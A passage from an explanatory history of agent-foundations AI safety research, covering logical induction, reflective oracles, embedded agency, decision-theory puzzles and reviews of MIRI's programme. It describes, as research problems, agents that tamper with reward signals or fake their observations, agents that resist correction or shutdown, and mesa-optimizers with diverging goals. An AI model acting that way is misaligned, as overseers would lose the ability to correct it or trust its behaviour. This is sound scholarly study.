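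Logical induction meets two of the 2013 aims the original system missed. It is computable, and it gives a reasoner grounds to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. An agent that must make one irreversible decision on day 100 has no guarantee about its prices that day. The traders also learn only from claims they can eventually settle, so the market may forever keep a substantial price on a false claim that someone will eventually press the button, if arithmetic cannot refute it. The criterion also provides no rule for choosing actions. The problem with actions A and B can return, because an agent that never takes A gets no evidence to correct its beliefs about A.

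### Reflective oracles

The other line of work dealt only with what programs will output, rather than with all of mathematics. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability above p?", even when M itself consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

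Suppose M queries an oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that value the oracle may give either answer. Random answers avoid the contradiction here, as slight uncertainty about P('H') did in the 2013 system. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits Fallenstein and colleagues with proving in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Jan Leike and colleagues with showing in 2016 that some are limit-computable.

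With such an oracle, an agent can treat equally powerful agents as ordinary parts of the world. In Hibbard's coin-matching game, if the player who wants a match showed heads with probability 0.6, the other would always show tails, and the first would then switch to tails. The game is stable only when both players show heads with probability 0.5, and the oracle's random answers can keep them there. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

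Reflective oracles offer an answer to the "grain of truth" problem from game theory, the problem of finding beliefs for the players that give some probability to each other's best strategies. AIXI does not meet this condition, because none of its hypotheses contains an agent like AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a class of limit-computable strategies that meets it for every computable game. Some of these strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know the rules at the start. They use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

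*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions from experience instead of planning them all. Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's over time, but only if its true policy is among those it considers possible. The paper shows that reflective oracles can meet this condition, as can a variant it calls a reflective universal inductor. It points out that Self-AIXI, despite modelling itself, still does not regard itself as part of its environment.

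Reflective oracles achieve the 2013 aim of consistent self-reference, and they let an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself. They cover less than the 2013 logic, which assigned probabilities to every mathematical sentence. They also do not solve the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent must press a button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may otherwise do as it likes. If the oracle gave a probability of 0.9 to a press at step 5 or later, the probability of a press after step 5 could be at most 0.9. The agent at step 5 would then have to press, making the probability 1 and contradicting the oracle. The same argument rules out any probability below 1, so the oracle must give a probability of 1 at every step. That answer is consistent even if no agent ever presses the button.

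## What agent-foundations research took over from these proposals

By the end of 2014, MIRI's researchers had a collection of paradoxes, partial repairs and unfinished designs. Soares and Fallenstein turned these into the institute's technical agenda, which gave the agent foundations research programme its name. The agenda sets out six topics on which they thought theorists could already make progress, but it does not describe a safe AI.

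### Six topics and their origins

| Topic | Main question | Earlier work on the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find in its model the things its goal refers to? | AIXI, de Blanc's ontological crises, Hibbard's model-based utility functions |
| Decision theory | What would have happened if the agent had acted differently? | The comparison of actions in AIXI's value equation, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory |
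| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a claim that the agent could settle only by a long calculation? | The probabilistic logic of Christiano and his colleagues |
| Vingean reflection | When should an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct an agent that could resist them? | Armstrong's utility indifference |
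| Value specification | How can an agent learn what people value? | Hibbard's happiness recognizer, Dewey's value learner, Christiano's definition by deliberation |

Soares and Fallenstein cite Hutter, de Blanc, Armstrong and Christiano, but no paper led by Hibbard, Dewey, Schmidhuber, Orseau or Ring. For the last five, the table shows that they worked on a shared problem, but not that Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged drawing on their work.

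The agenda gives priority to problems that few people were studying and that would be unsafe to leave to future AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because many computer scientists were already working on it.

The question about world-models has two parts. AIXI considers every computable environment, but an agent inside the world should consider only environments that contain it, and nobody had defined the set of such environments or a simplicity prior over it. The agent must also find its goal in whatever model it learns, which is the difficulty behind de Blanc's ontological crises.

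Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, rather than about the facts themselves. Suppose a ball enters a complicated machine and leaves by one of two chutes. An agent may know every part of the machine and still be unsure which chute the ball will use, because it has not worked out how the parts will move the ball. Standard probability theory excludes this kind of uncertainty by assuming that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

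Besides corrigibility, the agenda's work on error tolerance also includes the question of how to make an agent that has little effect on the world. Restricting the agent to its own hardware is not enough. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The algorithm found one that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

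On values, Soares and Fallenstein restate Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard with a new example, in which an agent trained on pictures of happy people may build simple animatronics that imitate happiness. They propose that the system identify ambiguities in its examples and ask about them. In Yudkowsky's example of three smiles and twelve other pictures, it would find that two rules fit and ask whether a smiley face counts. This would help, but the examples leave a vast number of ambiguities. The system has to distinguish those people care about, such as whether the smiling figures are human, from those they don't, such as whether there is a breeze.

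Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to argue for theoretical research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can complete that search, but practical programs approximate it, and the ideal explains why their shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

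### Vingean reflection

Vingean reflection means reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot foresee because it is smarter. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict such an agent. A parent agent cannot check each of its successor's moves in advance, so it has to trust the successor for more general reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing verification methods to check that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general has to run a whole war and is useful only if it finds strategies its makers did not think of. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the everyday example of a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each step on arrival, and relies on their later self for the rest.

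The Gödel machine must trust its new proof searcher whenever it replaces the old one. Later researchers took up this problem but not the claim that a proof search would solve it. Demski and Garrabrant noted that the results up to 2019 covered only limited agents, such as those that accept any sufficiently good action.

Agent-foundations researchers also look at the relationship from the successor's side. A very capable AI trying to help its makers would be in a similar position to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want inconsistent things or believe in objects that do not exist, and cleverly chosen questions could make it appear to want almost anything. Armstrong treats the danger of biased questions as a fault in the learning rule, but here the helper may not know what an unbiased question would be.

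### An agent that its environment computes

AIXI is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this separation in stages. They began with an agent that can rewrite itself but has limited time and memory. They then let the environment alter the agent's code and memory, so the agent proposes its next program but the environment determines which program it gets. Finally, they removed the separate computer running the agent, so the environment runs the agent along with everything else.

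Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ the state, at step t, of the part of the world that the utility function examines. The value of a sequence of states is

v(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + v(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight on step t. The sum covers all possible next states. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest v(π₁).

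Unlike the older value equations, this one has no "max" over actions. The program's later choices are events in the world that ρ predicts like any others, so the only choice left is the designer's choice of π₁.

A delivery robot whose computer and wheels share a battery shows why the older equations fail. The battery holds 10 units of energy. The robot can use 6 units to plan an efficient route, on which it delivers 2 parcels per remaining unit, or 1 unit to run a simple rule that picks a slower route, on which it delivers 1 parcel per remaining unit. The older equations compare the routes as if choosing used no energy, so they give the efficient route 10 × 2 = 20 parcels and the slower one 10. With that energy subtracted, the robot delivers (10 − 6) × 2 = 8 parcels by planning and (10 − 1) × 1 = 9 by using the simple rule.

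Subtracting a penalty for planning from the value of the efficient route would not fix the older equations, because the right penalty depends on the program. A program with the efficient route already stored would deliver all 20 parcels. The value of an action therefore depends on how the robot arrives at it, and only comparing whole programs accounts for this.

Orseau and Ring's embedded agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or better code. Neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can represent such a change, although a designer could add a special procedure that lets outsiders propose new code to a Gödel machine. No embedded agent can earn the most reward in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that reads its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

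Another of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square has to avoid them or fend them off. The designer uses the utility function to choose the agent, but the function need not be written anywhere in the square, and the agent may survive by means that don't involve it.

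Demski and Garrabrant object that this definition depends on a kind of superintelligent designer who views reality from outside and selects the agent, which an agent inside the world cannot do. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this, and they avoid the problem of self-reference by scoring each program without specifying how the best one reasons. Their equation defines what a good embedded agent would achieve but gives the agent no method for achieving it. When Fallenstein and Soares tried to supply one in 2014, they ran into both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

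### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold every possible game in his mind, but he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot model it fully, and she is made of parts that she or others can alter. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

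"Embedded Agency" describes its list of problems as largely a rearrangement of the 2014 agenda. It groups world-models with logical uncertainty, and trust in successors with corrigibility and value learning. It keeps decision theory separate. Its standard example in decision theory is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10.

Suppose the agent knows its own code. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

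1. If P is provable, a long enough search will find the proof, and the agent will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

More thought does not help, since the proof is valid. An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will not take the $10, the expected result of taking it is undefined, because the calculation divides 0 by 0.

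Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. A robot that almost always turns left might expect to turn right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and so expect a right turn to end badly. Having the agent occasionally try each action at random corrects many such errors. But a rare, unpredictable act can have different results from a habit. A security guard who steals once at random might not be caught, but an employer who could judge the guard's character would never hire a habitual thief.

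Demski and Garrabrant also take over Dewey's 2011 distinction between maximizing a reward signal and maximizing a utility function. If an agent maximizes the output of a box that issues rewards, it has a reason to tamper with the box. If it instead uses the box as it is now to score each plan's predicted outcome, a plan to tamper gets a low score. They say that wireheading then "vanishes", which is too strong, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function and still fakes the observations that the function takes as input. Demski and Garrabrant do add that an agent learning from people may change what those people want.

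Their fourth group of problems, subsystem alignment, has no section in the 2014 agenda. A search through many possible programs may find one that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Its goal only has to produce good results during the original search. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might find a program whose goal is to knead dough, which works until the program can get dough without making pizza. The idea applies directly to machine learning, where engineers select a network by its performance and often cannot tell what goal, if any, it has acquired.

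### From complete designs to separate puzzles

The early authors mostly proposed whole agents. Schmidhuber specified a machine down to the bit that triggers a rewrite, and Hibbard described how his agent would learn, question people and combine their ratings. Agent-foundations researchers isolated one problem at a time, such as how an agent treats a shutdown button or chooses between two banknotes. A small puzzle makes it clear which assumption causes a failure. But solutions to separate puzzles may not fit together, and nobody has combined them into an agent.

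The treatment of human values changed even more. In 2012, Christiano had tried to write a formula that would output the right utility. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone could write out the full intentions behind even a simple task, and looked to learning from examples and behaviour. They mention Christiano's method of extrapolating a person's judgement only as a sketch of one possible approach to moral questions that the operators cannot answer themselves.

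Most of the practical work on values then moved to machine learning. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. Companies later trained language models in a similar way. This method is closer to Hibbard's 2001 recognizer than to any of the formal definitions that followed it, because one system learns to predict human reactions and another is trained to produce what the first scores highly. Yudkowsky's objection that the learned score may favour the wrong things also applies to this method.

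### The dispute over the programme's worth

Muehlhauser and Hibbard argue that testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist. For future agents, they propose "exploratory engineering", which means using the mathematical structure of whole classes of them to deduce how they would behave. They compare it to the study of spaceflight before Sputnik and to Alan Turing's analysis of computers before anyone had built one. The closest precedent they give is Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson used a theoretical model to identify a weakness that security researchers then worked on.

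The comparison with spaceflight is the weakest, because rocket pioneers knew the laws of motion that govern every rocket, whereas no one has shown that every advanced AI will maximize expected reward.

MIRI's leaders defended a more specific strategy in a 2013 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add safety to a powerful AI late in its development. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, expected the easiest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. He thought a system designed for safety would need a different architecture from the start.

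Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research was done, the later engineers could add safety. Amodei asked why it should matter that nobody fully understands a statistical vision module if the AI using it can recognize the module's limits. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with well-understood learning algorithms that only supply beliefs. He worried much more about learned components that choose actions, and most about those that control self-modification.

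Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky said that if 1,000 draws from an unchanging barrel had gone well, he would put the chance of the next one failing below 1 in 1,000, but that an AI that becomes superintelligent or rewrites itself is no longer drawing from the same barrel. Steinhardt replied that this did not make theorem-proving the only alternative, and that the brain stays robust because no single small part controls its decisions. Yudkowsky is right that this limits statistical guarantees, but Hibbard's objection to relying on proofs still applies.

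In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky led, carried out the most thorough outside review of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five recent results for it, favoring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Eight academics and four technical advisers, including Christiano, Amodei and Steinhardt, took part in the reviews. Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

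The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The funder gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

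The review has weaknesses as an assessment of the programme. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, Christiano, was the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. It had not yet written up logical induction, which it considered its best result, so no outside academic assessed it. Open Philanthropy (2017) later renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, while noting its earlier reservations.

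The advisers' warning about deep learning has become more compelling, because today's most capable systems are trained neural networks, which contain no explicit utility function or proof search for a theorem to describe. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called this part of MIRI's work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

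Demski and Garrabrant answer that critics look for too direct a connection. They do not expect a real AI to take the $5 or to reason in formal logic. They compare their work to science, and most other safety research to engineering. They think people who build powerful systems with confused ideas about agency will understand those systems badly. This is a reasonable case for some basic research, but it makes the programme hard to evaluate, because no particular failure or success of a trained network would count clearly for or against it. A stronger case would need an example of the theory helping engineers find or fix a fault they would otherwise have missed.

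### MIRI's change of course and work since 2025

In May 2016, before the review was complete, MIRI announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from the machine learning of the time. It welcomed Open Philanthropy's grant as support for both agendas (MIRI 2016). It later turned to new research that it kept largely private, and in 2020 it reported that this research had mostly failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent-foundations team left.

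The theory continued elsewhere, in a small field of academics and independent researchers. Demski and his colleagues' 2025 work on trust continues the study of Vingean reflection without requiring proofs, and London and Mohseni's study of uncertain values continues the work Dewey began. Others have used reflective oracles to build agents that can predict themselves.

Hutter has returned to the criticism that AIXI is defined as separate from the world it acts in. In 2025 he and Cole Wyeth published *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an attempt to state AIXI's alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur. They concentrate on a variant that uses one universal distribution to predict both its observations and its own actions. This agent's model of the world includes its choices, but need not represent the machine that computes them. A version of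 the delivery robot that predicted its own route perfectly could still leave out the energy it uses to make the prediction.
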